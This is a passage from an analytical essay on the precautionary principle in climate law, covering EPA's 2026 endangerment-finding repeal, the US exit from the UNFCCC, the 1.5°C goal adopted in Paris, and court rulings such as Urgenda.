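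By the time EPA announced the final rule, on 12 February 2026, it had dropped that ground. In *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026), the agency states that it does not rely on the Energy Department's report for any aspect of the decision. It gives three main reasons for the repeal:

- **The meaning of the statute:** EPA now reads "air pollution" in this part of the act as pollution that harms people through local or regional exposure, which excludes gases that do harm by warming the whole planet.
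- **The major questions doctrine:** under this rule, developed by the Supreme Court, an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it decides matters of great economic and political importance.
- **Futility:** EPA considers the standards pointless because they would barely change the global temperature.

EPA therefore based the repeal on its lack of statutory authority. It still expressed "concerns" about the 2009 science and said it was not endorsing that science, but it wrote that its conclusion would hold however scientists resolved their debates. On this reading of the act, EPA could not regulate these emissions even with complete certainty about climate change, so a rule against using uncertainty as an excuse for inaction does not help opponents of the repeal.

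The agency probably had tactical reasons for the change. Opponents could have challenged a new scientific judgment in court, and a later administration could have reversed it. If judges accept that the act does not cover global warming, later administrations will need a new law from Congress. The Energy Department's report had also become a liability. In a court filing quoted by Menton (2026) in *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation*, opponents of the repeal say a federal judge found that the group behind the report had violated transparency laws. That ruling concerned how the group worked, not its science.

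Doubt about climate science may still have been part of the political motive. At the White House event for the repeal, Trump said the 2009 finding "had no basis in fact" and called climate change a scam, E&E News reported in *EPA yanks attacks on climate science from endangerment repeal*. In *What They Are Saying* (2026), EPA also promoted the repeal as saving more than $1.3 trillion, although it did not use its full cost-benefit analysis as a legal ground.

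The futility argument depends on accepting standard climate models, if only for the sake of argument. The EPA used them to estimate that eliminating all greenhouse gas emissions from American vehicles would lower the global temperature by about 0.013°C in 2050 and 0.037°C in 2100. It assumed the actual standards would achieve about half as much. The normal variation in measured global temperature over the past decade was 0.14°C, so nobody could detect a change this small.

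The coal company made the same argument about a single power station. American vehicles produce more greenhouse gas than most countries do, so most governments could make the argument about their countries' total emissions. EPA had answered it in 2009 by arguing that every contributor must do its part. Article 3.3's call for comprehensive policies partly supports that answer, but the article's rule about delay does not apply to an argument that action would be futile.

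The repeal took effect on 20 April 2026. Twenty-four states, joined by counties and cities, had challenged it in the federal appeals court in Washington on 19 March, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program. The main difficulty for EPA is the Supreme Court's 2007 judgment that greenhouse gases are air pollutants under the act. EPA replies that the judgment did not require it to regulate them. The case was still pending on 19 November 2026, as Jones reported in *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests* (2026).

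### Leaving the convention

On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered the government to withdraw from 66 international organisations and treaties, including the climate convention. The order followed a review of agreements "contrary to the interests of the United States", and the White House said that many of the bodies promoted "radical climate policies". As with the repeal, scientific uncertainty was not the stated ground. Bush had rejected Kyoto but promised to work within the convention, and Trump's first administration had also stayed in it.

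Simon Stiell, the head of the convention's secretariat, also appealed to American interests in his reply, UN Climate Change's *Step back from climate cooperation will hurt U.S. economy* (2026). He warned that withdrawal would harm jobs and living standards as wildfires, floods and storms grew worse.

The United States gave formal notice on 27 February 2026 that it was withdrawing from the climate convention. Under Article 25, a withdrawal takes effect a year after notice, so the country remains a party until 27 February 2027, according to the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026). It is the first country to announce that it is leaving the convention, as Carbon Brief points out in *What Trump's US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean*. Its separate withdrawal from the Paris Agreement took effect on 27 January 2026.

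Article 3.3 still applies to the United States until its withdrawal takes effect, but the government has also neglected treaty duties that are much easier to enforce. Just Security notes that it failed to submit a mandatory report on its emissions in 2025. A government that does not file a required report is unlikely to change its policy because of Article 3.3, which is worded only as a "should".

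A later president could reverse the decision by depositing the necessary document, and the country would rejoin the convention 90 days later. Just Security's contributors argue that the Senate's 1992 approval would still be sufficient. The United States would have to rejoin the convention to return to the Paris Agreement. The federal government did not attend the November 2026 climate conference in Antalya, Turkey, but American politicians there promised that the country would return to the agreement "with humility" (Volcovici 2026, *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31*).

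## The choice of a 1.5°C limit in 2015

The 1.5°C limit in the Paris Agreement fits the logic of Article 3.3 better than any other decision in the climate negotiations. In December 2015 governments agreed to try to limit warming to 1.5°C above the pre-industrial temperature, although experts had told them that the science on 1.5°C was weaker than the science on their existing limit of 2°C. It is much less clear that Article 3.3 influenced the decision.

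### From 2°C to 1.5°C

The 2°C limit began as a rough reference point that the economist William Nordhaus used in the 1970s in early work on the costs and benefits of cutting emissions. European Union ministers adopted it in 1996, its first appearance in politics according to Climática's *1.5 and 2°C*, and the Union's heads of government confirmed it in 2005 and 2007. In December 2009 it became part of the Copenhagen Accord, a political deal that the full climate conference took note of but did not adopt.

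The small island states wanted a lower limit. Two days before the accord, Grenada's prime minister, Tillman Thomas, spoke for their alliance, AOSIS, and asked for warming to stay "well below 1.5 degrees Celsius", as Common Dreams (2015) recounts. The islands' reason, as in 1991, was the threat from rising seas. *Why 1.5C matters*, which takes the islands' side, argues that the target "was never about feasibility; it was about safety".

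The islands had little research to cite. The climate physicist Piers Forster points out in an article for the University of Leeds that in 2009 there had been no full scientific assessment of what level of warming was safe. Neither 2°C nor 1.5°C had been fully assessed, so the islands were asking governments to replace one unproven limit with another.

In June 2010, AOSIS and most other parties wanted the convention's secretariat to write a technical paper on ways of limiting warming to 1.5°C and 2°C. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 31 May* (2010), Saudi Arabia, Oman, Kuwait and Qatar opposed the request, and the parties left it out of their conclusions.

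In Cancún that December, governments compromised by formally adopting the aim of holding warming below 2°C and agreeing to review it between 2013 and 2015. The review would cover their progress and whether the limit was adequate, given the convention's objective of preventing dangerous climate change. They would also consider strengthening the limit, possibly to 1.5°C, "on the basis of the best available scientific knowledge". The best available knowledge may still be poor, so under this wording a government could support 1.5°C without having to show that the science was settled.

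### What the experts told governments

Between June 2013 and February 2015, government delegates met scientists and officials in a series of sessions called the structured expert dialogue. According to the UNFCCC's *Report on the structured expert dialogue on the 2013–2015 review* (2015), 53 experts gave presentations and another 20 joined the discussions. Thirty of the experts came from the IPCC, and others from bodies such as the World Health Organization, the World Bank and the International Energy Agency. Delegates asked about 260 questions. Two co-facilitators, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, wrote the final report, so its advice is theirs, not the IPCC's.

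The world had by then warmed by about 0.85°C since 1880, and the experts described existing damage, including to coral reefs, fisheries and crop yields. The co-facilitators concluded that governments should think of 2°C as a "defence line" rather than a "guardrail", a term that implied any warming below 2°C was safe. Governments should defend this line stringently, they said, while trying to keep warming well below it. The table shows the main differences the experts expected between 1.5°C and 2°C of warming.

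| | At 1.5°C | At 2°C |
|---|---|---|
| Land and freshwater species | Most can move fast enough to keep up with the changing climate | Some cannot |
| Coral reefs | Up to half may remain | Very high risk of mass bleaching |
| Long-term sea level rise | May stay below 1 metre | May exceed 1 metre |
| Arctic summer sea ice | Some may remain | Much reduced, and possibly lost |
| Crops | Some scope to adapt | High risk, with some potential to adapt |

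The evidence for a 1.5°C limit was thin. The IPCC had assessed 102 important risks at 2°C and 4°C, but not at 1.5°C, so its scientists used their estimates for the 2030s, when they expected warming of roughly 1.5°C. They counted each step up in a risk, for example from low to medium, as one unit, and found that the risks averaged about half a unit higher at 2°C than in the 2030s. They warned that the two sets of estimates were not strictly comparable.

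According to the summary of the fourth session (UNFCCC, 2015), the senior IPCC scientist Chris Field was worried about unlikely disasters such as the collapse of the Antarctic ice sheet. Because such risks are so hard to predict, he saw value in "taking a precautionary approach and adopting a more stringent target".

The co-facilitators gave similar advice in the last of their ten main messages. They accepted that the science on 1.5°C was "less robust" and that governments might have to keep considering that limit as more findings appeared. They also said it was unclear whether the risks would rise gradually between 1.5°C and 2°C or some would jump. They suggested that governments might wish to take a "precautionary route" in the meantime by aiming to keep warming as far below 2°C as possible. This advice closely follows the reasoning of Article 3.3, although the message does not cite it.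 The advice was also vaguer than what the islands wanted, because it did not commit anyone to a number.

The experts pointed out that a stricter limit had its own dangers. It would cost more and rely more on removing carbon dioxide from the air, for instance by growing crops for fuel and burying the carbon released when power stations burn them. Those crops would compete with food for land, and some of the necessary policies might slow the reduction of poverty. Ottmar Edenhofer, an IPCC economist, replied that climate change, unlike cutting emissions, could cause severe, widespread and irreversible harm. If he was right, the stricter limit passes Daniel Steel's test of consistency, because it does not threaten a catastrophe like the one it is meant to prevent.

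The experts also explained why greater uncertainty calls for lower emissions. Warming rises roughly in proportion to the total carbon dioxide that people have emitted, so any limit on warming implies a maximum total, known as a carbon budget. Suppose the best estimate is that emissions containing 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon will cause 2°C of warming, but they might cause 2.5°C. To stay within 2°C in either case, the world has to stop at 800 billion tonnes. If the best estimate stays the same but the warming might reach 3°C, the world has to stop at about 670 billion tonnes.

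### Demands for proven science

Most delegates at the Bonn talks in June 2015 wanted to keep 1.5°C under discussion and to call for more research on acceptable levels of warming. Saudi Arabia blocked the draft, which it could do alone because the parties decided by consensus. According to *Saudi Arabia blocks drive to tighten global warming cap* (2015), its delegation argued that endorsing 1.5°C and asking for more science on it would imply that 2°C was inadequate, which was against the rules of the negotiation. This was a weak argument, since the purpose of the review was to find out whether 2°C was adequate. Climate Action Network complained in *No see! No hear! No say?* (2015) that China and India had taken the Saudi side.

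The dispute continued in Paris that December. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 29 November* (2015) describes a draft decision with three options: keep the 2°C limit, keep it but strive for 1.5°C, or replace it with 1.5°C. Saudi Arabia and China wanted only to take note of the experts' report and thank them for it. On 5 December Saudi Arabia, speaking for the Arab Group, said that a goal for governments' efforts "needs to be substantiated by proven science". *India and Saudi Arabia reject science for 1.5 degrees goal* (2015) reports that oil-rich countries also argued there was too little research on how to keep warming to 1.5°C.

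They had a point about the research, as the co-facilitators had admitted. But Saudi Arabia's demand for proof is hard to take at face value, because it had opposed the technical paper in 2010 and the call for more research in Bonn, and in Paris it questioned whether an IPCC special report on 1.5°C would add anything. India's motive was probably different, since a lower limit leaves poorer countries less room to emit as their economies grow.

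On 11 December, the day before the conference adopted the agreement, Climate Action Network campaigners answered "Saudi Arabia" and other doubters by quoting Article 3.3 in *An Ounce of Prevention Is Worth a Pound of Cure* (2015), adding "remember it?" They ended the quotation in the middle of the paragraph's second sentence, just before the condition about cost.

Article 3.3 was a good answer to the demand for proven science, because it rules out a very similar excuse. It was a weaker answer to doubts about whether 1.5°C was achievable, because a government may reasonably ask whether a plan can work. A temperature goal is also not quite a "measure", since it does not reduce emissions until governments act on it. In any case, the campaigners were late, because most parties were already willing to include 1.5°C by 9 December, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin.

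### The goal before the evidence

Under Article 2.1(a) of the Paris Agreement, governments aim to hold warming to "well below 2°C" and pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. The 2°C wording is firmer, though the International Court of Justice later treated 1.5°C as the primary goal.

The review was supposed to help governments decide whether to change the limit, but the committees responsible for it did not agree. Laurent Fabius, the French foreign minister and president of the conference, moved the question into the negotiations on the Paris Agreement. Governments adopted the new goal on 12 December and formally completed the review the next day, in a decision that repeated the goal.

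The detailed science came almost three years after governments chose the limit. In Paris they asked the IPCC for a special report on 1.5°C, which it published in October 2018, after Saudi Arabia threatened to block the summary over a passage on how national pledges were inadequate. *A history of the 1.5°C target* (Cointe and Guillemot, 2023) concludes that the target "originated with a political impetus" and that the IPCC endorsed it afterwards.

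The IPCC found large differences between the effects of 1.5°C and 2°C of warming. It expected coral reefs to decline by a further 70–90% at 1.5°C and by more than 99% at 2°C. In 2015 the experts had thought that up to half of the reefs might survive at 1.5°C, so better evidence made even the stricter limit look more dangerous. It also made clearer how quickly emissions would have to fall. To stay at or close to 1.5°C, the world would have to cut its carbon dioxide emissions by about 45% from 2010 levels by 2030.

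### Precaution or bargaining

Governments chose the 1.5°C goal before they had good evidence on that level of warming. This fits the precautionary principle, but there are simpler explanations for their choice.

One explanation for the limit is that the islands were good at building coalitions. The Marshall Islands had been hosting informal meetings of about 15 ministers from different regions, and this group grew into the High-Ambition Coalition. The coalition eventually represented up to 100 countries and asked for a clear long-term goal and five-yearly reviews. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that some people thought its show of unity had marginalised the countries outside it. Rich countries had joined the islands by 4 December, when *Is Saudi Arabia The Big Bad Wolf Of The Paris Climate Talks?* (Mandel and Montague, 2015) reported that Germany, France and the United States had all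 signalled support for mentioning 1.5°C.

The island states may also have won the 1.5°C limit partly because they conceded on compensation. The agreement has a separate article on loss and damage, meaning the harm from climate change that countries cannot avoid or adapt to, but governments stated in the accompanying decision that the article provides no basis for liability or compensation. A rich country that feared large claims could see a temperature goal as the cheaper concession.

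The goal was easy for governments to accept because it did not bind any country to a particular cut. Each government must submit a national plan, but it chooses its own target and has no legal duty to achieve it. The plans submitted by the end of the conference covered about 95% of the world's emissions and would have led to warming of about 3°C. Ministers in Geneva in 1990 had accepted precaution but refused a target, whereas governments in Paris accepted a very demanding collective target that left each country free to do too little to meet it. Far fewer governments would have agreed to the 1.5°C goal if it had come with binding national limits like those in the Kyoto Protocol.

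UNFCCC's *Relevant decisions of the COP and conclusions adopted by the subsidiary bodies* (2017) reproduces what governments decided about the review in Cancún, Durban, Doha and Paris. These texts do not mention precaution or Article 3.3. They list equity and countries' differing responsibilities as the review's guiding principles and refer more generally to the convention's "relevant principles and provisions". The decision that completed the review cites Article 2, on the convention's objective. Governments cited Article 3 as a whole when they adopted the Paris Agreement, but the agreement itself does not mention precaution.

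Governments had come closer in October 2010, two months before Cancún. UNFCCC's *A Shared Vision for long-term cooperative action* (2010), a draft from talks in Tianjin, lists rival limits of 1°C, 1.5°C and 2°C in square brackets. Another bracketed phrase says that a lack of full scientific certainty "about different technologies" should not be a reason for postponing action. That phrase would have answered the later argument that nobody knew how to keep warming to 1.5°C, but the paragraph on the temperature goal that governments adopted in Cancún does not include it.

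Governments would very probably have chosen the same goal without Article 3.3. The experts' precautionary advice is more likely to have influenced the choice. Rueanna Haynes, who negotiated for the islands, told Carbon Brief that the dialogue's underlying message was that the 2°C goal was inadequate. The islands could now cite an official report for that view. In the decision completing the review, governments took note of the co-facilitators' ten messages, one of which recommends the precautionary route. But the islands had been asking for 1.5°C since 2009, so the advice strengthened an existing demand.

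### Where warming stands in 2026

By early 2026 the world had warmed by about 1.4°C. The year 2024 was the first to average more than 1.5°C above the pre-industrial level, and 2025 was slightly cooler. Scientists judge the goal by an average over about 20 years, so governments have not yet missed it. The UN Environment Programme expects the 20-year average to pass 1.5°C within the next decade, after which the world could return to the limit only by removing large amounts of carbon dioxide from the air.

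Some scientists now think the limit was too high. In JURIST's *Every fraction of a degree matters* (2025), the glaciologist Chris Stokes discusses research on the ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica, which hold enough water to raise sea level by almost 65 metres. The research suggests that 1.5°C of warming could eventually raise sea level by several metres, and that a safer limit for the ice sheets would be close to 1°C, which the world passed within a few years of the Paris conference.

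## The Urgenda case and other national courts

In June 2015, a court in The Hague ordered the Dutch state to cut emissions by at least 25% from the 1990 level by the end of 2020, the first order of its kind in the world. The campaign group Urgenda, short for "urgent agenda", had sued the state together with 886 citizens. Six months after the ruling, governments agreed in Paris on a temperature goal that bound no country to a particular cut in emissions. Higher courts upheld the Dutch order in 2018 and 2019.

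Precaution had more influence in the Urgenda case than in the climate negotiations because the judges could connect it to duties that Dutch courts enforce. But Urgenda would probably have won without it.

### Twenty per cent or twenty-five

According to the final judgment of the Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2019), Urgenda and the state agreed that climate change was a real threat to people in the Netherlands and that Dutch emissions had to fall by 80–95% by 2050. They disagreed about how much of that reduction the country had to make by 2020.

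Urgenda's figure came from the IPCC's 2007 report. In the report's scenario for a reasonable chance of staying below 2°C, developed countries as a group would cut their emissions by 25–40% by 2020. The Dutch government had aimed for 30% until 2011. In 2009 its environment minister told parliament that a cut of 25–40% was "necessary to stay on a credible track" towards the 2°C limit. After 2011 the government aimed only for its share of a European Union target of 20%. Cox (2016), who represented Urgenda, writes that at the time of the first judgment the state was aiming for a 16% cut and expected to achieve 17% at most.

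The state argued that it could make up the difference by cutting faster after 2020. This repeated the 1990s dispute about timing, except that governments had now agreed on a ceiling. A later start uses more of the carbon budget. The state's own target for 2030 became 49% below the 1990 level. If Dutch emissions fell in a straight line from 2020 to that target, starting at 20% below the 1990 level instead of 25% would add a quarter of a year's emissions at the 1990 rate, or roughly 55 million tonnes of carbon dioxide.

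The state also argued that the extra cut would have no measurable effect on the global temperature. This was true, since 55 million tonnes of emissions warm the world by much less than a ten-thousandth of a degree. The Dutch Supreme Court rejected the argument because every country could use it to avoid its share of the cuts. The judges wrote that "no reduction is negligible" and cited the US Supreme Court's judgment in *Massachusetts v. EPA*. The EPA took the opposite view in 2026, when it called American vehicle emission standards futile.

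### How precaution entered Dutch law

Dutch citizens cannot enforce Article 3.3. The District Court held in 2015 that Urgenda could not derive any legal obligation from the climate convention, which consists of promises between states. But Dutch civil law contains open standards, such as the rule that people must take proper care not to harm others, and judges must decide what these standards require in each case. The court used international agreements to help decide this, and called their influence a "reflex effect" in national law.

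In the leading Dutch case on proper care, from 1965, a customer fell through a cellar hatch that a delivery man had left open in an Amsterdam café. The Supreme Court decided that the care a person owes depends on how likely an accident is, how serious it would be and how much trouble it would take to prevent. The District Court applied this test and the convention's principles, including precaution, to the state's handling of climate change. It concluded that cutting emissions by less than 25% was careless.

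In 2018 the Court of Appeal upheld the order on a different basis, the European Convention on Human Rights. Its Article 2 protects the right to life, and its Article 8 protects private and family life. Unlike Article 3.3, both bind the state in cases that residents bring before Dutch courts. Under European case law, a government that knows of a "real and immediate" risk to people must take suitable steps against it.

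The Supreme Court agreed in December 2019. The European Court of Human Rights had not yet decided a climate case, so the Dutch judges had to work out how it would approach one. They relied on its "common ground" method, in which judges interpret human rights in light of other international rules and widely shared views, even if these are not binding. The Dutch judges could therefore use statements from climate conferences to help define a binding duty.

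The judges listed Article 3.3 with other provisions of the climate convention and concluded that each state "has an obligation to take the necessary measures" according to its responsibilities and means. They quoted only the article's opening instruction to take precautionary measures, leaving out the rule about scientific certainty and the condition about cost. They also treated the word "should" as an obligation, which the United States had tried to prevent in 1992. They could do this because the binding force came from the human rights treaty.

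### What the judges decided about uncertainty

In paragraph 5.3.2 of its Urgenda judgment, the Supreme Court held that a state must take preventive measures even if it is uncertain that the danger will materialise. The court called this consistent with the precautionary principle, citing a European judgment about pollution from a Romanian gold mine rather than Article 3.3.

They then applied the rule to a sharp rise in sea level, which they thought could make part of the Netherlands uninhabitable within a few decades. Spier (2020), in *‘The “Strongest” Climate Ruling Yet’*, says this was probably a "slip of the pen". Few experts expect the sea to rise by more than a metre this century, and dikes could normally cope with a rise of that size. The mistake did not affect the result, because the state had already accepted that the danger was real.

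The state's best scientific argument was that the IPCC's next report, from 2013–14, had made the older range of 25–40% out of date, because it had no targets for 2020 and described many routes to the 2°C limit. But 87% of the report's scenarios for staying within the limit assumed that people would remove carbon dioxide from the air. The judges replied in paragraph 7.2.5 that no technology could yet do this on a sufficient scale, and that basing policy on it would mean taking irresponsible risks, contrary to the precaution that human rights law and Article 3.3 require.

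The court used Article 3.3 to settle a scientific dispute only in this instance, and it stretched the text somewhat. Governments wrote the rule about delay for states that refuse to act because the danger is unproven, whereas the Dutch state was postponing action because it expected an unproven remedy. The extension is sensible because waiting for such a remedy can delay action as much as waiting for proof of the danger.

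Paragraph 7.2.10 concerns the 1.5°C and 2°C temperature limits. Both are based on estimates, and dangerous changes might begin at a lower temperature, for example if ice melts faster than expected. The judges concluded that precaution calls for "more far-reaching measures". This goes beyond the weak form of precaution, because it treats uncertainty as a reason to do more.

It is also the weakest of the passages, because it sets no limit on what a state must do. Spier asks whether it would require the fastest possible cuts even if they destroyed the economy, and prefers to read it as a call for whatever is reasonably feasible. The order itself required much less, only a cut at the bottom of the 25–40% range, and the judges accepted that human rights law may not impose an impossible or disproportionate burden on a state.

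Paragraph 63 of the Court of Appeal's judgment contains the passage closest to the wording of Article 3.3, although lawyers often credit it to the Supreme Court, which summarised it. The appeal judges accepted that no one could be fully certain the ordered cut would be effective. They held that this did not entitle the state to do nothing, and that a "high degree of plausibility" was enough. Article 3.3 sets no such standard of evidence. The *Advisory opinion on Cassation* (2019) records that the state challenged the use of precaution, but the Supreme Court upheld the judgment.

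The appeal judges also applied precaution to the state's forecasts. By 2018 forecasters expected emissions to be cut 23% by 2020, with a range of 19–27%, so the Netherlands might have reached 25% without further action. The judges considered the chance of falling short unacceptable and wanted measures that were "as safe as possible".

### Who had to explain

The state lost mainly because it did not justify cutting emissions by only 20% by 2020. It had once told parliament that a cut of less than 25% was not credible, and it never gave a scientific reason for changing its mind. In paragraph 7.4.6 the Supreme Court held that the state had to show why 20% was still responsible, taking precaution into account. The state had said only that there "are certainly possibilities" for faster cuts later. It had also confirmed to the appeal judges that its targets for 2030 and 2050, extended backwards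 in a straight line, implied a cut of 28% by 2020.

The state therefore had the burden of proof. The judges based this mostly on European human rights cases, in which governments have to justify their environmental policies with detailed data, and the precautionary principle made the burden somewhat heavier.

Even without precaution, the judges could have relied on the state's earlier target, its lack of an explanation and the many conference decisions endorsing the 25–40% range. They could also have rejected the claim that the range was out of date, because some of those decisions came after the IPCC's 2013–14 report and no technology existed for removing carbon dioxide on a large scale. Precaution made the judgment easier to write, and it may matter more in a closer case. Article 3.3 mattered even less than precaution in general, because European case law already contained the principle.

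### What happened to Dutch emissions

The government appealed in September 2015, although according to Urgenda it was already taking steps to meet the target. Over the next three years, the forecast cut in emissions for 2020 rose from 17% to 23%, largely because a new method of calculation raised the estimate of emissions in 1990 and so made the fall since then look larger.

Some of the progress came from policy. The government closed the Hemweg coal power station in Amsterdam at the end of 2019, five years early, specifically to help meet the order. In April 2020 it announced further measures, including limits on the remaining coal stations, but most came too late to make much difference that year.

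By then the pandemic had reduced road and air traffic, and the winter had been mild. Dutch emissions in 2020 were about 25.5% below the 1990 level, first estimated at 24.5%. The state had met the target by half a percentage point and would probably have missed it in a normal year. In 2021 emissions rose again, to about 24% below the 1990 level.

The order changed policy, since the government would hardly have closed Hemweg so early without it. But the 2020 result is poor evidence of the size of its effect, because either the pandemic or the weather could have determined whether the state reached 25%.

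### A consensus or a policy choice

Lando (2022) argues in *Should Courts Decide Climate Policies?* that the Supreme Court mistook a policy choice for a scientific consensus. Climate scientists can estimate what a given amount of warming would do. How quickly a country should cut its emissions also depends on costs, economic growth and the discount rate, and economists disagree about all of these. William Nordhaus, whose early work the 2°C figure came from, concluded in 2019 that the best policy in his central case would let the world warm by 3.5°C by 2100. Nicholas Stern, who used a much lower discount rate, wanted far more drastic cuts.

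The disagreement is mostly about which goal to choose, and the Dutch state had already chosen one. It accepted the limits of 1.5°C and 2°C, so the judges had to decide whether its plan was consistent with its own goal, not whether Nordhaus or Stern was right. In the terms of the 1990s debate, Lando wanted a cost-benefit analysis, while the court's question was closer to one of cost-effectiveness. On that question Urgenda had some support from the UN Environment Programme, which had warned in 2013 that later action would be harder, costlier and riskier.

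Lando's argument about the 25% figure is stronger. The IPCC's range was for developed countries as a group, and even a firm commitment to 2°C does not determine how much the Netherlands should cut at home. It could have paid for cuts in India or China, or spent more on research. Power stations in the European Union also trade emission allowances under a common cap, so if a Dutch station closes, a Polish one may buy its allowances and emit more. The Court of Appeal answered that no one could assume other countries would do less. This answer was weak because under a fixed cap the rise in emissions elsewhere follows from the rules of the market. That rise has become smaller since the Union began cancelling some unused allowances.

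The Dutch state's lawyers could have made more of these points. The Supreme Court noted that the state had not claimed that other countries had agreed to take on part of its share, nor shown that its aid to poorer countries had reduced emissions by any particular amount. Lando sees this as a general weakness of climate lawsuits, because judges in civil cases depend on the evidence the parties bring, and a government that calls itself a climate leader is unlikely to tell a court that 3.5°C of warming might be optimal.

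He also objects that precaution gives no way to weigh a risk of catastrophe against ordinary costs. Suppose a billion-dollar measure would remove a one-in-a-million chance that a million people will die. On average, the measure would save one life for a billion dollars, which no health ministry would pay. A rule that requires action whenever there is a real risk of disaster and a plausible remedy would still require it. This is a fair criticism of paragraph 7.2.10, but the court had a separate limit on cost, the ban on disproportionate burdens. The state offered little evidence that the 25% target would exceed that limit, mentioning only the short time left and the effect on Dutch companies' competitiveness.

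Lando cites the judges' statement that emissions and warming have a linear connection as evidence that judges struggle with climate science. He says the link is logarithmic, but the judges were about right. Warming rises roughly linearly with total emissions, as carbon budgets assume, although it rises logarithmically with the concentration of carbon dioxide.

Spier, a former adviser to the Supreme Court, calls the judgment courageous and finds its analysis of the international consensus convincing. He accepts that a new government may change its predecessor's policy, but not that it may abandon a target without proper scientific backing when all the evidence is against doing so. He writes that politicians have the first say, but that this should not be "a fig leaf for allowing politicians to ruin the planet".

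Spier mainly worries that if courts order only what governments already agree is necessary, the consensus may become a ceiling, which is nearly the opposite of Lando's concern. He thinks the world will probably exhaust its carbon budget well before 2050, the usual date for reaching net zero emissions, so a court that follows the consensus would order too little. He wonders whether precaution would allow judges to go further, and the judgment does not settle this.

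Spier's view is more persuasive than Lando's in the Urgenda case, because the state had set the goal and endorsed the range, then offered no reasons for missing it. Lando's objections would be much stronger if a court overruled a government that had a detailed and costed alternative.

Another critic, the lawyer Lucas Bergkamp, objects to the court's reading of "immediate". The judges took it to mean that a risk threatens people directly, even if the harm is decades away. According to Lando, Bergkamp fears that this reading could also let courts decide how much a country spends on defence, since war directly threatens everyone. But the court said that judges should intervene only in clear-cut cases, and few defence questions have an agreed minimum like the one in this case.

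### Precaution in other courts

Australian judges were using the precautionary principle well before Urgenda sued, often because their country's planning and environmental law included it. *Revisiting Precaution in Domestic Climate Change Litigation* (Angstadt, 2025) describes several of their decisions.

In *Gray v. Minister for Planning* (2006), a court in New South Wales considered the environmental assessment for a large coal mine. The assessment left out the emissions from burning the coal, which would be far greater than those from mining it. Although it was uncertain how much burning the coal would add to climate change, the court held that a precautionary approach required the assessment to cover those emissions, so that the minister would have enough information to judge the risk of serious or irreversible harm. Precaution probably affected the ruling, but the ruling dealt only with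 what information the assessment had to include. The minister approved the mine the following year.

The planning tribunal in neighbouring Victoria rejected precautionary arguments in two cases. In 2001 opponents of a wind farm argued that its turbines might kill birds, and the tribunal found too little data on bird strikes to apply the principle. In 2005 opponents of a shipping terminal argued that its effects were uncertain, and the tribunal found that they were not uncertain enough for the principle to apply. A party that relies on precaution thus needs some evidence of harm, but not so much that the question is settled. The wind farm case is also a small example of Sunstein's objection, since the opponents used precaution against a measure that would reduce emissions.

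The same tribunal was more receptive in 2008, when it refused permission for houses on low-lying land near the coast. No one knew how far the sea would rise there, and the tribunal thought a precautionary approach supported refusal. This is one of the clearer cases in which precaution may have changed the result. Refusal was also easy to order, because a few landowners bore the cost and the houses could be built elsewhere.

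In Norway, environmental groups challenged licences to explore for oil in the Barents Sea. Spier reports that an appeal court agreed in January 2020 that a risk of harm was enough, in line with the precautionary principle, but found that the possible emissions were not important enough to make the licences unlawful. Norway's Supreme Court upheld the licences that December. Spier thinks the Dutch approach would have led to a different result, because new oil fields are hard to reconcile with a country's duty to do its part.

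In 2020 Ireland's Supreme Court struck down the government's climate plan because it was too vague to satisfy the country's climate act. Like the Dutch court, it considered technologies for removing carbon dioxide. It agreed that their future was uncertain, but thought the government should still estimate how much it expected to use them. The Irish court required the government only to be open about relying on such technologies, which the Dutch court had refused to allow.

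Germany's Federal Constitutional Court took a third approach in March 2021, in a case brought by the activist Luisa Neubauer and other young people. The German climate act required a 55% cut in emissions by 2030 but contained little about the years after that. An official expert council had estimated that Germany could emit another 6.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from 2020 onwards and still do its share to limit warming to 1.75°C. Under the act, the country would use up almost all of this by 2030.

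The German judges did not need Article 3.3 because their constitution requires the state to protect the natural foundations of life for future generations. They held that lawmakers must therefore take account of reliable signs that serious or irreversible harm is possible, even if the science is uncertain. But because the estimated budget of 6.7 billion tonnes was also uncertain, they did not find the 2030 target itself unlawful. Uncertainty about the budget thus left parliament more freedom, whereas in the Urgenda case uncertainty about the temperature limits had been a reason to demand more.

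The young people won on a different argument: a country cannot get its carbon budget back once it has used it, so generous limits before 2030 could force severe restrictions on people's freedom afterwards. The judges ordered parliament to set out the path beyond 2030 in more detail. Within months parliament had gone further, raising the 2030 target to 65% and bringing forward the date for net zero emissions from 2050 to 2045. The political effect was larger than in the Netherlands, though a federal election that September also gave the parties reasons to act.

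### Precaution when the science is firm

Angstadt doubts that precaution will remain as useful to those who sue for stronger climate policies. It helped them when scientists were still unsure how far people were changing the climate, but scientists are now much surer and can increasingly link particular damage to past emissions. A lawyer who keeps appealing to precaution may imply that the science is weaker than it is. More companies and campaigners are also going to court to weaken climate rules, and uncertainty helps their case.

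Newer lawsuits often depend less on predictions. Residents of the Indonesian island of Pari sued the cement company Holcim partly over floods that had already damaged their homes and businesses. A Peruvian farmer, Saúl Luciano Lliuya, sued the German energy company RWE over a glacial lake that had grown as the ice melted. But his claim still depended on a forecast, because the lake had not yet flooded his house. A German court dismissed the case in May 2025 after experts put the chance of a damaging flood over the next 30 years at about 1%.

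The warning is sound for the basic science. Article 3.3 is a rule about incomplete evidence, and the evidence that people are warming the planet is complete enough without it. The shipping terminal case shows how a tribunal may respond when a lawyer cites the article to prove that point. However, EPA's repeal of its endangerment finding shows that opponents of regulation do not always need uncertainty.

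The Urgenda judges applied precaution to two questions that were still poorly understood, not to prove that the climate was warming. The questions were at what temperature the danger becomes severe and whether anyone will be able to remove carbon dioxide on a large scale. Better climate science may eventually answer the first. The second depends on engineering, money and politics, so a government that counts on carbon removal will still be taking a risk however well scientists understand the climate.

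## The international courts' climate opinions of 2024 and 2025

In 2024 and 2025 three international courts gave advisory opinions on climate change. An advisory opinion is a court's answer to a legal question, usually from an international body. There is no defendant, and the judges cannot order anyone to do anything, whereas the Dutch judges in the Urgenda case could order their government to cut emissions.

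States do not have to obey an advisory opinion, but it describes duties that the judges think states already have, and those duties are binding if the judges are right. A government cannot prevent an opinion by refusing to take part. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, can hear a dispute between states only if both sides consent, but the UN General Assembly can ask the court for an advisory opinion without such consent.

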